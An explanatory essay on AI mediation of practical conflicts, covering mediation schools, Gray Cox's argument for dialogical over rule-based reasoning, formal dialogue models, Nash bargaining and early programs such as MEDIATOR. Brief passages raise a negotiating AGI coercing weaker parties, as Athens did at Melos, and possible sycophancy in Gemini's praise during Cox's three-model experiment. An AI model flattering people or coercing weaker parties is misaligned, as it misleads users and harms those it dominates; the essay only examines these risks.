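# Can AI systems resolve practical conflicts through collaborative dialogue?

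## What mediators do

In mediation, a neutral third party, the mediator, helps people in conflict reach their own agreement but has no power to impose one. Families use mediation in divorces, companies in contract disputes, and governments in wars. Trained mediators are in short supply, and researchers have begun to build AI systems that take over parts of their work. Before these systems existed, the philosopher Gray Cox (2015) argued in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI* that computers could learn the creative side of conflict resolution, where people find a solution nobody had proposed at the start, and that this takes a different kind of reasoning from applying rules to a case.

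### Who decides

In a negotiation, the parties talk to each other directly, and there is no deal unless they agree to it. Mediation also requires their agreement. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which administers both mediations and arbitrations, describes mediation as direct negotiation that continues with the help of a neutral intermediary. In arbitration, the parties hand their dispute to one or more arbitrators, who hear both sides and decide it for them. Their award is final, and a court will not usually reconsider the merits. More than 165 states have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges them to enforce foreign awards, with a few exceptions.

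The mediator's lack of power is also the legal test. Under the United Nations convention on mediated settlements, which opened for signature in Singapore in 2019, a process counts as mediation only if the third person has no authority to impose a solution, whatever the parties call it. A program that heard two people's complaints and issued a binding ruling would therefore be arbitrating, even if it were called a mediator.

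In a mediation, the parties have to persuade each other, even when the mediator carries the messages, whereas in an arbitration they address a tribunal that decides the case under the applicable law, as WIPO explains in its guide to mediation. The parties to a mediation can consider whatever they like, including their future dealings, and either can leave after the first meeting. Some contracts combine the procedures by sending the dispute to arbitration if mediation hasn't settled it within 60 or 90 days. The prospect of paying for arbitration gives both sides a reason to try to settle.

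Some disputes are poorly suited to mediation. WIPO's examples include deliberate counterfeiting, where one side is acting in bad faith, and cases where a party wants a precedent or public vindication, which a private compromise cannot provide.

### Four strategies and one shared flat

The best-known guide to negotiating well is *Getting to Yes*, by Roger Fisher and William Ury (1981; later editions with Bruce Patton). They wrote it for negotiators, but mediators rely on the same ideas. An ordinary quarrel can illustrate all four of the book's core strategies.

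Marta and Joe share a flat. Marta wants silence after nine in the evening and guests no more than once a week. Joe wants to have friends round whenever he likes. They have argued about it for a month.

Each of their demands is a *position*. The first strategy is to look behind positions for *interests*, the needs or concerns that explain why a person wants something. *Six Guidelines for “Getting to Yes”*, a short restatement from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, gives the example of a homeowner who refuses to allow a development because of worries about noise or the value of the house. Mediators find interests mostly by asking "why?". When they ask Marta and Joe, they learn things that neither had mentioned. Marta has exams in the spring and studies in the living room because her bedroom has no desk. Joe moved to the city last year and can't afford to meet people in bars.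 These interests are mostly compatible, even though the positions contradict each other.

The second strategy is to invent options that leave both people better off, before anyone argues about which to accept. While Marta and Joe were arguing about nine o'clock, they overlooked several. Marta could put a desk in her bedroom. Joe could have people over on Thursdays, when Marta has a late class. They could also keep strict quiet during exam weeks and relax it afterwards.

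Some disagreement will survive this, and for that Fisher and Ury recommend objective criteria, meaning standards that don't depend on what either party happens to want and that both can look up. Say the building's rules set quiet hours from eleven. That gives Marta and Joe a default for ordinary nights which neither had to extract from the other. (The strategy has a soft spot, since people can disagree about which standard is the relevant one. Marta might prefer to ask how much sleep a student needs.)

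Fourth, they separate the people from the problem. Joe read Marta's note on the fridge as an insult, and Marta took his music the next evening as revenge. Agreeing on a later cutoff time for the stereo will not repair that hurt, and Joe should not have to make concessions on guests to be forgiven. They need to discuss the hurt separately. The Program on Negotiation describes a labour-management group that handled such moments with a rule that only one person could get angry at a time.

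Critics, including scholars of cross-cultural peacemaking such as John Paul Lederach, object that the method is based on North American assumptions about how people fight and reconcile.

### Trade-offs, joint gains and impasse

Marta and Joe disagree about quiet hours and guests. Suppose each divides ten points between the two issues according to importance. Marta gives 8 to quiet hours and 2 to guests, while Joe gives 3 to quiet hours and 7 to guests. Suppose also that getting half of what one wants on an issue is worth half its points.

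| Settlement | Marta | Joe | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Marta's terms on quiet hours, Joe's on guests | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Joe's terms on quiet hours, Marta's on guests | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The second row is a *trade-off* (negotiation researchers also call it logrolling), in which each side gives way on what matters less to it in return for what matters more. Both do better than under the even split, which most people would call the fair compromise. The *joint gains* of an agreement are the value it creates for all the parties taken together. The *integrative potential* of a dispute is the extent to which the parties' differing priorities allow such gains, and it can be zero. If Joe had also put 8 on quiet hours and 2 on guests, every row would add up to ten, and Marta could gain a point only if Joe lost one.

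Researchers like this kind of scoring because it turns the quality of a deal into a number. But they choose the issues in the table in advance, so it has no row for Thursdays, when Marta is out and Joe's guests don't affect her. A negotiator, human or machine, could be good at finding the best row in the table but poor at noticing that one is missing.

A dispute that ends without agreement has reached an *impasse*. WIPO says the parties should settle when each thinks some option serves its interests better than anything it could get elsewhere, such as in court. So an impasse can be the right result. If a friend offers Joe a room that is worth 9 points to him, he should move out of the flat rather than accept any option in the table. An impasse is regrettable when a good deal existed and the parties missed it, and counting agreements is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

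Two sensible people can miss such a trade, often because neither will say what they care about least. If Joe admits that quiet hours hardly matter to him, Marta can accept the concession and offer nothing in return. A mediator can get around this by meeting each party alone, in a session called a caucus, and promising confidentiality. Under WIPO's rules, what a party admits or offers in the mediation generally cannot be used against it in later proceedings. After hearing both sides in private, the mediator may see a trade that neither would have risked proposing.

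In a typical mediation, the mediator and the parties first agree on ground rules, including whether there will be caucuses. They then gather the facts, name the issues, explore the parties' interests, and develop options. Finally, they compare those options with what each party could get by other means. If every party prefers one of the options to its alternatives, they write it down as a settlement.

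### Three schools

That sequence describes a *facilitative* mediator, who guides the discussion and leaves the outcome to the parties. Zena Zumeta, a mediator and trainer, writes in *Styles of Mediation* that this was the only kind of mediation taught in the 1960s and 1970s. Facilitative mediators ask questions, look for the interests behind the parties' positions and help the parties analyse options. They do not recommend terms or predict what a court would do. Many of the early ones were volunteers with no special knowledge of the subject of the dispute.

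*Evaluative* mediation developed around the courts, modeled on the settlement conferences that judges hold. The mediator, usually a lawyer, goes back and forth between the parties in separate rooms, points out the weaknesses in each case, predicts how a judge or jury would see it and may propose terms, which the parties are free to refuse. An evaluative mediator would tell Marta and Joe that the lease doesn't mention guests and that a complaint from either of them would probably fail.

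Mediators of the third school, called *transformative*, try to change how the parties deal with each other, whether or not they settle. Bush and Folger, who founded the approach, hold in *Transformative Mediation* (2010) that people are troubled most by how conflict makes them behave. It leaves them feeling weak and self-absorbed, each party's hostility feeds the other's, and the relationship keeps getting worse. To counter this, the mediator supports "empowerment", in which a party becomes calmer, clearer and more able to decide, and "recognition", in which a party becomes more open to the other's point of view. The parties run the process and the mediator follows. The United States Postal Service chose this model for its programme on workplace disputes.

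Bush and Folger cite research for their view, including a study that asked people to describe conflict in metaphors. Nearly all the negative metaphors expressed either powerlessness or alienation from the other person. This is decent evidence about what conflict feels like, but weaker evidence about what people want from a mediator, since somebody who feels powerless may want a settlement above all. Bush and Folger also grant that the question of why people care so much about repairing the interaction is more a matter of belief or ideology than of research.

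The schools have quarrelled for decades, sometimes over whether the others are doing mediation at all. Zumeta reports complaints that evaluative mediators are heavy-handed and may be wrong about the case, and that facilitative and transformative mediators take too long, too often end without agreement and cannot protect a weaker party. A 2000 Florida rule lets mediators give information and advice they are qualified to give, as long as they stay impartial and leave the decision to the parties. A Michigan rule from the same year allowed judges to order people into facilitative processes but not evaluative ones. Most mediators mix styles in practice, but the disagreement still matters when testing a mediator, because the schools would judge the same session differently. If Marta and Joe part on speaking terms but without a deal, a transformative mediator could count the session as a success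 even though it would get zero on a scoring table.

### Handing the role to a machine

Researchers can test AI systems on three skills that run through this work. The first is negotiating, which means working out what each side values and finding a deal that beats the alternatives. The second is inventing options. The third is *reframing*, which means describing a conflict in new terms so that people see different options. Metaphor is one of the main ways to do it. If Marta and Joe talk about the living room as territory, they would naturally ask who holds it. Thinking of it as a rehearsal room shared by two bands would lead them to ask who has it when, and they might then think of a timetable. Cox names brainstorming and metaphorical thinking as activities that people can teach and that computers could learn.

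Most current research uses *large language models* (LLMs). Developers train an LLM on a very large body of text to predict, piece by piece, how a text continues, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. A researcher can give it a role through written instructions, telling one copy to be Joe and keep Joe's ten points private, and another to be a neutral mediator who asks about interests and never decides. This makes experiments inexpensive, but the disputants and the mediator may all share the tendencies of a single model, unlike real disputants.

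*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) gives a fair idea of what a mediator does in practice. Each human participant played one of three roommates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. The researchers gave the other two roommates preferences that left room for trades that would benefit everyone: one needs strict quiet and prefers to clean the bathroom, while the other is relaxed about noise outside exam periods and prefers to clean the kitchen. The system handled pre-mediation, the private conversation in which a mediator prepares one party before everyone meets. It used several copies of the LLM GPT-4o, each with its own instructions. One estimated the participant's priorities and mood. Another held the conversation in eight phases, starting with building rapport and later covering trade-offs and the other side's perspective before closing. A third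 checked each message and rejected any that asked more than one question or merely flattered. The last wrote a summary for a human mediator. The system had no information about the other roommates' preferences, as a human mediator might not at that stage. Because it spoke with only one party, it never had to manage two angry people at once.

The question is whether an AI system can help people in a real conflict reach an agreement that they accept, and that they would have missed or reached less well on their own. Several kinds of evidence bear on this, some more directly than others. Engineers have built systems that compute a settlement from stated preferences, which shows how much of a mediator's job explicit procedures can cover. Other tests measure single skills, such as inventing options or handling metaphor. Some researchers have models bargain with each other or mediate recorded or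 simulated disputes, where nobody has anything to lose. Experiments with people come closer to real conflict, and training studies help show whether a model can get better at mediation with practice. Interpretive research on how communities understand their own conflicts raises the question of what a mediator has to know before it can help at all. The last kind of evidence is the experience of mediators and disputants who already use these tools.

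## The argument that dialogue is not rule-following

Cox wrote the 2015 article about a larger problem than mediation. He wanted to improve the odds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, would turn out friendly to them. One obvious plan is to give such a system the right moral principles and have it apply them to each case. Cox thought this was a bad plan, and that negotiators and mediators already had a better model of moral reasoning. The argument goes roughly like this:

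1. Mainstream moral philosophy looks for a *decision procedure*, a fixed method by which one reasoner derives the right choice from given principles and facts.
2. People who resolve conflicts talk back and forth until everyone consents, so no party can fix the outcome in advance.
3. As they talk, they revise what they take their interests to be, which options exist and which criteria matter. One party therefore can't compute the outcome with an algorithm of its own.
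4. The creative parts of this work are still skills that people teach each other.
5. Computers could learn them too, given the right initial programming, suitable learning environments and social research that interprets what things mean within a community.

Cox calls reasoning *monological* when one party can complete it alone from fixed premises. In *dialogical* reasoning, the parties revise meanings, interests and options together until they consent.

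### One judge and a rule

Cox has two principles mainly in mind. Jeremy Bentham's greatest happiness principle favours whichever act produces the most happiness overall. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative permits only acts whose underlying principle one could will everybody to follow. Someone who accepts either principle and knows the facts should be able to work out what to do without consulting anyone, much as a judge decides a case. (Judges do hear both sides first, so the comparison is a little hard on judges.)

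Cox doubts that this would work, though a programmer might find it convenient. The principles are ambiguous and often clash with people's intuitions, and centuries of philosophy have not produced a plausible set of rules to replace them. In *Moral Machines*, which Cox cites, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen tried to turn ethical theories into algorithms and found the approach unworkable for real-time decisions. Students who run into these difficulties tend either to pick one theory and defend it against every objection, or to decide that ethics is just opinion. Cox worries that a superintelligent student would reach the second conclusion and then see no reason to favour human beings.

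His main example comes from the first lecture of *Justice*, a Harvard University course on moral reasoning taught by the political philosopher Michael Sandel. Sandel asks the students to imagine a transplant surgeon with five dying patients, each of whom needs a different organ. A healthy man who came in for a checkup is napping in the next room, and Sandel asks whether the surgeon should take his organs to save the five. According to the transcript on VoiceTube, a language-learning site, a student suggests waiting until one of the five dies, then using that patient's four healthy organs to save the other four. Sandel calls this a great idea, except that it has wrecked the philosophical point.

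In Cox's retelling, four patients need organs, and the student would sacrifice one of them to save the other three. The difference matters because this still means killing someone, whereas the student in the lecture proposes to kill nobody.

Either way, Cox thinks a teacher should want more of this. A graduate who later holds some power shouldn't agonise over a forced choice if there is a simple way to change the situation. He notes that the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg also treated dilemmas as fixed when studying children's moral development, and that Carol Gilligan replied that girls and women often try to redefine such problems instead of choosing a side.

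Sandel has a fair defence. He had just asked the class whether they would steer a runaway trolley away from five workers and into one, and most said they would. He wanted to know whether they would also kill one person to save five in a hospital. To find out, he had to rule out answers that avoided the choice, as an experimenter holds other conditions constant.

A more awkward problem for Cox is that the student thought of the solution alone, without consulting any of the patients or getting anyone's consent. The example shows that a reasoner can do better by questioning the options on offer, but one person can do that without talking to anyone.

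Sandel's teaching also doesn't fit Cox's categories well. In the second lecture, he says the class started with judgments about particular cases, looked for the principles behind them, and revised each in light of the other when a new case came up. One person can do this alone, so it isn't dialogical, but it isn't quite monological either because the premises don't stay fixed.

### The Rainbow Rule

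Cox traces both Bentham's and Kant's principles to the Golden Rule of treating others as you would have them treat you. The rule works well in a kindergarten, where a child who has taken a toy can imagine losing one, but less well between people who want different things. Cox asks how a grandparent could treat a child as she would want the child to treat her, and points to the missionaries who spread both the Golden Rule and their own customs around the world.

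A defender of the rule could say that the grandparent should imagine *being* the child. Cox replies that people are bad at this, and that anyone with much experience has often felt sure of what another person wanted and been wrong. He thinks it is usually better to ask, and therefore proposes the "Rainbow Rule": treat others as they would have you treat them.

Taken literally, the rule would not help Marta and Joe, the flatmates from the previous section. If each did what the other demanded, they would just swap sides, with Joe keeping silent after nine and Marta insisting that he have friends round whenever he liked. Cox illustrates this difficulty with a family of seven planning a picnic. He calls the rule a guideline about what kind of agreement to look for, and says that people still have to negotiate to find one. He also points out that differences can make this easier. International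 trade thrives when countries value opposite things, and Marta and Joe had a good trade-off available for the same reason.

The Rainbow Rule comes with a different idea of objectivity. Cox compares moral truths to the fact that the Earth is round, whereas philosophers have often wanted them to resemble Newton's laws, which hold everywhere and follow from a few axioms. Other planets needn't be round, and the Earth hasn't always existed, but its shape doesn't depend on anybody's beliefs, and people can confirm it from many points of view. Historians and community groups mean something like this when they ask someone to be more objective by considering all sides of the story. On this view, a decision is more objective if it is less partial and includes more of the interests at stake.

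The comparison is limited because the Earth was round before anyone discussed its shape, whereas an arrangement for the living room doesn't exist until Marta and Joe make one. Including more interests also probably doesn't always improve a decision. If Joe mainly wanted to humiliate Marta, an agreement that gave some weight to that wish would be worse, even though it would be more complete.

Cox also acknowledges that negotiators may happily agree on something that harms people who aren't in the room. Marta and Joe could settle on loud parties every Thursday and forget the family downstairs. Cox says that negotiators should consider absent people, other creatures and moral principles too. This is sensible, but somebody then has to judge whether the agreement wrongs the neighbours, using a standard other than Marta and Joe's consent. A mediator can at least mention the neighbours without taking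 the decision away from Marta and Joe. Cox also grants that some people can't or won't negotiate constructively, and says that dealing with them takes careful judgment.

Cox's harshest case is Melos, a small, weakly defended island that Athens ordered to submit in 416 BC. According to the historian Thucydides, the Athenians offered no moral justification, saying that the strong take what they can and the weak suffer what they must. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Cox compares this with Hitler's negotiations with Chamberlain, and admits that an AGI trained to negotiate might develop interests or an ideology that led it to behave the same way.

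Cox offers the Rainbow Rule partly as an answer to this danger. But it would have protected the Melians only if the Athenians had followed it. If the Melians had followed it and treated the Athenians as the Athenians wanted, they would have surrendered. So the rule is most useful when the stronger party follows it, which is presumably why he wants to instil it in machines that may one day be stronger than people.

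### When talk fails

The surgeon's patients will die if everyone keeps talking, and the driver of a runaway trolley has no time to consult anyone. Someone has to choose in such cases, even if the choice is to do nothing. Cox says that a search for solutions isn't guaranteed to succeed, but he gives no general method for deciding what to do when it fails. In a note he accepts fixed procedures for standard cases, such as a robot that delivers items in a hospital or clears mines from a battlefield. But those cases are easier than a conflict over values with a deadline and no agreement, for which he offers little guidance.

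This matters less for an AI mediator than for other AI systems, since people whose mediation fails can still turn to a court or a landlord, or find a new flat. An AI assistant that has to book one of two holidays before midnight can't leave the choice undecided. Even in mediation, what people expect to happen if the talks fail affects what they say during them. Athens, for example, could bargain as it did because it expected to win the siege.

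*Pollinators for a Truly Smarter Planet* (Cox, 2019), an article about rural development and Gandhi, gives more attention to power. It describes villages whose deliberations went badly wrong after a few residents got money from relatives abroad, or guns from the state. Gandhi used petitions, investigative committees and negotiation, but also boycotts, sit-ins and non-cooperation, and Cox counts all of these as parts of dialogical reasoning. That definition is generous, since a boycott changes what the other side stands to lose as well as what it believes.

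Cox writes that after decades of international climate talks, governments had produced no treaty that offered real promise of dealing with climate change. He blames this on states that see only their own territory and resources. Brad Gibson, reviewing Cox's 2023 book in Friends Journal (*Smarter Planet or Wiser Earth?*), calls the talks perhaps its most illustrative example. Cox may be right about the cause, but if successful talks count as dialogue and failed ones as monologue in disguise, no failure could count against his theory. To test it, one would need to decide which conversations are dialogical before knowing how they turn out.

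### Every computer follows rules

An LLM produces each reply through a fixed series of calculations, usually with some random choice among likely words. If dialogue could not involve any kind of rule-following, no computer could take part in it, and Cox's hope that computers could learn it would contradict the rest of the argument.

There is no contradiction, because Cox denies only that a single party could settle a conflict by running an algorithm on it. A program that asks Marta why she wants silence has computed one turn of a conversation, and the outcome depends on her answer. In the 2019 article, Cox contrasts algorithms with "approaches", which are closer to advice on how to look for new ideas in a general kind of conflict. His example is the dispute between Egypt and Israel over the Sinai peninsula. Each side wanted the territory, but Egypt mainly cared about sovereignty, and Israel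 about not having an army on its border. In the Camp David accords they agreed to return the land to Egypt and demilitarise it. "Look for interests" was good advice there, but nobody could have derived a demilitarised zone by applying it to the two demands alone.

An approach can involve a lot of calculation. Cox imagines someone campaigning for fair pay for peasants in India, who starts with prices and the cost of living. She can do the arithmetic alone, but she should expect people to question what "fair" or "livable" means, or what counts as wages. Fisher and Ury's objective criteria are open to similar questions. A union and a company may agree to tie pay to inflation and then disagree about which measure to use.

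A programmer could still write a program that redefines a problem, by having it search for new ways to describe the problem as well as for solutions under the old description. The program would lack the other people's contributions. But if a model had enough information about Marta and Joe to predict their whole conversation, including the moment when one of them thinks of Thursdays, it could compute the agreement by itself.

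Better prediction would undercut much of what Cox says about listening, which rests on how badly people guess what others want, but it would not replace consent. A correct forecast that Marta would accept Thursdays doesn't commit her to anything, just as a correct opinion poll doesn't elect a president. Prediction weakens one reason for asking people, which is to find out what they want. The other reason, which matters more for mediation, is that the agreement is theirs to make. This reason doesn't depend on a new kind of reasoning, so one could accept it while thinking that all reasoning is computation.

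Cox made a stronger claim after chatbots arrived. In the 2023 book *Smarter planet or wiser earth?*, he argues that AI is moving beyond classic Turing machines, which he associates with monological inference, towards "Turing children" that may become capable of dialogue. The new systems ask questions, take different points of view and respond to context. Taken literally, the contrast is mistaken, because a Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of step-by-step computation, can carry out anything that an LLM computes. The real change is that nobody writes the rules for an LLM's replies by hand, and the replies depend closely on what the other person has said. In College of the Atlantic's *Book suggests new vision for artificial intelligience* [sic], Cox says most AI researchers haven't got far with dialogical reasoning because they assume that rationality is what logicians do.

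### Programs that deliberate

In *Dialogue and Deliberation*, Loui and Moore (1997) compared two formal models of a negotiator. The first comes from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, and consists mainly of probabilities and strengths of preference. Formulas that compute a fair bargain from stated preferences belong to this tradition. The second came from two decades of AI research on agents that plan, search and argue. These agents can choose their language, change their plans, shift their focus and rebut each other's arguments. Loui and Moore thought that the second model might help practitioners more in framing a situation, and that it captured the cooperative phases of a settlement.

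Cox agrees with Loui and Moore that an account based on fixed preferences leaves out much of what negotiators do. But Loui and Moore found the missing part in formal models from AI, whereas Cox tends to treat formal methods as part of the opposing view.

Researchers later wrote rules for the conversation itself. McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons, in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*, presented the first formal framework for dialogues in which participants jointly decide what to do. It specifies what kinds of things they can say and the rules for saying them. McBurney and Parsons explain that researchers wanted such rules because software agents that are free to say anything have too many choices at every turn. A protocol narrows the choices without determining the conclusion. Human mediators also agree on ground rules with the parties.

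In *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) call for people and LLMs to have *inquiry* dialogues. Most earlier formal work dealt with persuasion, where each side builds its own arguments and tries to win. In an inquiry, participants build arguments together and may attack their own, because the aim is to find the best-supported decision.

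One of their examples is a conversation with an AI travel assistant. The assistant offers two beach holidays that fit the user's budget and tastes, one in Dubai and one in Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites an Amnesty International report of unethical labour practices in Dubai. The assistant then plans the trip to Miami, and ideally remembers the user's reason for next time.

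The underlying logic is simple. Call the argument for Dubai *A* and the argument for Miami *B*. They support incompatible choices, so they attack each other. An attacking argument *defeats* its target unless the target is preferred to it. At the start neither is preferred, so each defeats the other and the choice is unresolved. The user's point about labour practices is a new argument, *C*, which defeats *A*. Nothing defeats *C*, so *A* is rejected and *B* is accepted.

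To choose the assistant's questions, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use templates for common types of argument, each with a list of critical questions. In the template for proposing an action, the speaker argues that in certain circumstances the action will achieve a goal and so promote a value. This template has sixteen questions, including whether the circumstances are real and whether the action would damage some other value. The user's objection to Dubai answers the latter.

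In another example, a user wants to make abortion illegal because all humans have a right to life. The program raises a woman's right to choose. The user says that the right to life takes precedence, and the program asks why. The original claim no longer stands until the user defends that ranking. If the user also supports the death penalty, the program can point out the contradiction, and the user may narrow the principle to exclude people who have killed. The program is supposed to explore the user's reasoning, not push for a particular answer. This is close to Cox's point that criteria are themselves open to discussion.

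The mathematics pulls in the other direction. Let *K* be everything that the participants have asserted, or alternatively everything they believe. The researchers want the dialogue to meet this condition:

the dialogue establishes a claim *x* if and only if *x* follows from *K*

"Follows" here means by rules of reasoning that allow new information to overturn an earlier conclusion. If the condition holds, a single reasoner who had all of *K* would reach the same result. The participants need the conversation to collect *K*, since none of them has all of it at the start, and so nobody can predict the outcome. But once they have collected it, one of them could draw the conclusion alone, which makes the reasoning monological by Cox's definition.

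Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues also want dialogue to change what people believe, as in the case of the death penalty. They report that researchers had made progress on representing the move that exposes a contradiction, but had yet to formalise the change of belief that should follow. So the formal work lacked the part that Cox considers essential. The guarantee also depends on participants being honest and making every relevant move the rules allow. That assumption is reasonable for someone planning a holiday with an assistant, but less so for Joe, who would rather not admit that quiet hours hardly matter to him.

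The 2024 paper is a research plan with invented conversations, so it doesn't show how people would react. *Beyond argumentation*, a working paper from Stanford, has some evidence on this from two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants on contentious American policy issues. In one, an AI system that prompted people to spell out the arguments for their views moderated extreme positions on a gun regulation based on mental health, compared with reflective writing or help with grammar. This is encouraging for Socratic questioning, but it concerns people's own opinions, and two people with more moderate opinions can still both want to use the same living room.

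### Three models discuss Cox's theory

In *Dialogical Reasoning Across AI Architectures* (January 2026), Cox tested more directly whether LLMs can reason dialogically. He had Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o discuss "Viral Collaborative Wisdom", his own proposal for keeping AI beneficial, which treats the problem as one of relationship rather than control. In each conversation, one model proposed the theory and another responded with criticism. Cox ran one conversation for each of the six possible pairings of proposer and critic. Each conversation had six turns of two messages, for a total of 72 messages.

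Before starting, the models received a background document of nearly 5,000 words, which included an explanation of monological and dialogical reasoning. Claude also monitored the exchanges, rating each for things like intellectual honesty and depth of engagement, and wrote summaries in plain language. The instructions changed as the conversation went on.

| Phase | Messages | Mean length in characters | Main instructions |
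|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–2 | 24 | 6,628 | Present the theory; raise fundamental criticisms |
| Turns 3–5 | 36 | 9,414 | Dig deeper into how it works; press harder on weak points |
| Turn 6 | 12 | 6,516 | Explore common ground; identify remaining disagreements |

Cox reports that all three models engaged with the substance of the theory and raised different objections. Claude asked how anyone could distinguish an AI that had developed values from one that simulated them. Gemini worried about bias, and GPT-4o about the cost of holding so many conversations. Messages grew 42% longer from the early to the middle phase, and Cox takes this to show that the dialogue really deepened. At the end, the models proposed positions that no participant had held at the start, such as treating the theory as a transitional framework for current and near-term AI systems.

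Length is weak evidence of depth. The prompts for the middle phase told the proposer to dig deeper and the responder to press harder, and a model given such instructions will usually write more. In Cox's own data, the final messages were slightly shorter than the early ones, so if length tracked depth, the conversations would have been shallowest in the final turn, where he finds his most striking evidence of new ideas.

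Those new ideas are more interesting, but the models were prompted to produce them too. In the last turn, the proposer had to explore common ground and possible modifications, and the responder had to say where agreement had emerged. The transitional framework, which treats the theory as useful for now but doubtful for superintelligence, is a fairly natural compromise between its advocate and its critic. A good control would be to give a single model the background document and ask it for objections and a compromise. If it also produced this framework, the dialogue would have contributed little. The idea's origin is also unclear, because Cox credits it to one of the six conversations but lists it in an appendix among the ideas that emerged from his own exchanges with Claude.

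Claude had too many roles in the experiment. It took part in four of the six conversations and monitored all six, so it often rated exchanges it was part of. It also wrote the code that ran the experiment, analysed the transcripts and drafted parts of the paper, as Cox openly describes. To check the monitor, he had three copies of Claude rate the same excerpt, and they identified the same main pattern. This shows that Claude's ratings are consistent, but not that people would agree with them. Cox acknowledges that he had not yet compared them with ratings by human experts.

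He also reports no evidence that the models agreed too early out of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter whoever they are talking to. The responders were instructed to keep up their criticism, and Claude did. But Gemini ended its conversation with Claude by praising a "tour-de-force defense" and saying it was now convinced that the theory was a significant advance. The transcript alone doesn't show whether good arguments changed Gemini's mind or it was flattering Claude.

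The differences between the models' objections are plausible, but each model was the responder in only two conversations and Cox never repeated a pairing, so chance could explain some of them. Testing a proposal on several models is a good idea either way.

One small result fits Cox's theory worse than he thinks. In the pilot runs, the models got the name of the theory wrong 90 times out of 93, mostly by writing "Cooperative" instead of "Collaborative". Cox added a correction to every prompt, and in the experiment they got it right 90 times out of 93. He takes this as a sign that people and machines must maintain shared meanings through continuing dialogue. But an instruction from one party fixed the problem, and the models had no chance to discuss it.

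The biggest limitation for the question of mediation is that the models had nothing to settle. They discussed a theory of dialogue, and neither had a need the other could meet or an alternative to fall back on. Cox suggests practical negotiation, including resolving conflicts over resources, for future experiments.

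## Systems that compute a settlement

Cox denies that one party could settle a conflict by running an algorithm alone. This does not rule out a program that asks both sides what they want and computes an agreement from their answers. Engineers have built several such programs, and how well they work depends mostly on where their numbers and options come from.

### The Nash bargaining solution

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible agreements. Let uA and uB be what an agreement is worth to parties A and B, and let dA and dB be what each would have without one. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the option that maximises

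(uA − dA)(uB − dB)

among the options that leave neither side worse off than no agreement. Each bracket is what one side gains by settling. Multiplying the gains penalises lopsided deals: gains of 5 and 5 give 25, while gains of 9 and 1 give only 9.

Suppose two neighbours share a well. Having no agreement is worth 2 to each of them, and an even split of the hours is worth 5 to each, so the product of their gains from an even split is (5 − 2)(5 − 2) = 9. Then they talk and learn that one needs water at night and the other by day. Giving one the nights and the other the days is worth 9 to one and 8 to the other, which raises the product to 7 × 6 = 42. The formula selects this option only if somebody has listed it, so before the conversation it would have selected the even split.

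The units don't matter, because if one neighbour multiplies all her numbers by ten, every product grows tenfold and the same option wins. She therefore gains nothing by insisting that everything about the well is extremely important.

The settlement depends heavily, however, on each side's fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. Suppose the neighbours divide ten hours of pumping, each hour is worth one point to either of them, and A gets *x* hours. If both have a fallback of 2 points, the product of their gains, (x − 2)(8 − x), is largest at five hours. If A finds another source of water worth 6 points, the product becomes (x − 6)(8 − x), which is largest at seven, so A gets two more hours despite needing the well less. This describes bargaining power reasonably well, but it doesn't show that A deserves the extra hours. It also gives both neighbours a reason to exaggerate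 their fallbacks. If each claims a fallback of 6, no division of ten hours satisfies both, and they miss a deal that was available.

Conversation can also change the values themselves. Suppose the neighbour with the daytime hours learns that the pump will keep her baby awake, and her value for the night-and-day arrangement falls from 8 to 3. Its product drops to 7 × 1 = 7, and the even split wins again. The neighbours should rerun the formula with her new number, since she now knows more. It's less clear what they should do if her number fell because the other neighbour insulted her, or might rise again after an apology. While the conversation is still changing what they value, the formula has nothing fixed to maximise, and it doesn't determine when they should stop talking.

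Some researchers have developed mathematical models that account for changing preferences. *A Mediation Mechanism for Automated Negotiating Agents Whose Utility Changes over Time* (2013) describes a mediator that keeps searching for good deals between software agents as the agents' preferences shift. But tracking changes over time is easier than deciding which changes of mind to encourage.

### MEDIATOR and PERSUADER

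In the 1980s, Janet Kolodner and her student Robert Simpson at the Georgia Institute of Technology built MEDIATOR, one of the first programs in this area. It gave advice on everyday disputes over a single object. Like the other early programs, it had little to do with Nash's work. It used *case-based reasoning*, meaning that it recalled a similar past problem and adapted the old solution.

MEDIATOR started with a few categories of dispute (physical, economic and political) and a stock of plans for settling them. The plans listed in Simpson's *A Computer Model of Case-Based Reasoning in Problem Solving* (1985) include equal and unequal division, taking turns, games of chance or skill, recognised standards, and binding arbitration, which a mediator can suggest but not carry out. Simpson names *Getting to Yes* as one of the books behind the program's knowledge of the subject.

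*The Role of Experience in Common-Sense and Expert Problem Solving* (Kolodner, 1988) explains the method with a story about two sisters who quarrel over an orange. Their mother proposes giving them half each. One sister complains that she wants the whole peel for baking, so the mother gives her the peel and the other sister the fruit. The mother then reads that Egypt and Israel both want the Sinai and have rejected a proposal to split it down the middle. She remembers the orange and concludes that each country wants the land as a means to something else, and that she should look for what that is.

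Cox later used this same dispute to explain the difference between an approach and an algorithm. Kolodner and Simpson had shown that a program could store the approach, as a remembered failure with an explanation attached, and apply it to a new case. Their example also supports Cox on one point, since the mother would still have to find out the two countries' goals.

MEDIATOR classified the dispute, retrieved a case, adapted that case's solution and diagnosed any failure. Its dialogue was a proposal followed by feedback, which Kolodner says was simulated. The system therefore didn't have to get the sister to mention the peel, and drawing out that kind of information is often the hard part with real people.

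PERSUADER, by Katia Sycara at the same university, handled disputes between companies and unions, where wages and several other goals conflict at once. It worked in these steps:

1. Recall a contract from a similar dispute.
2. Adjust it roughly to fit the new company and union.
3. Check the result against the details of the case and against past failures.
4. Modify it and propose it to the parties.
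5. If a party refuses, change the proposal or argue for it.

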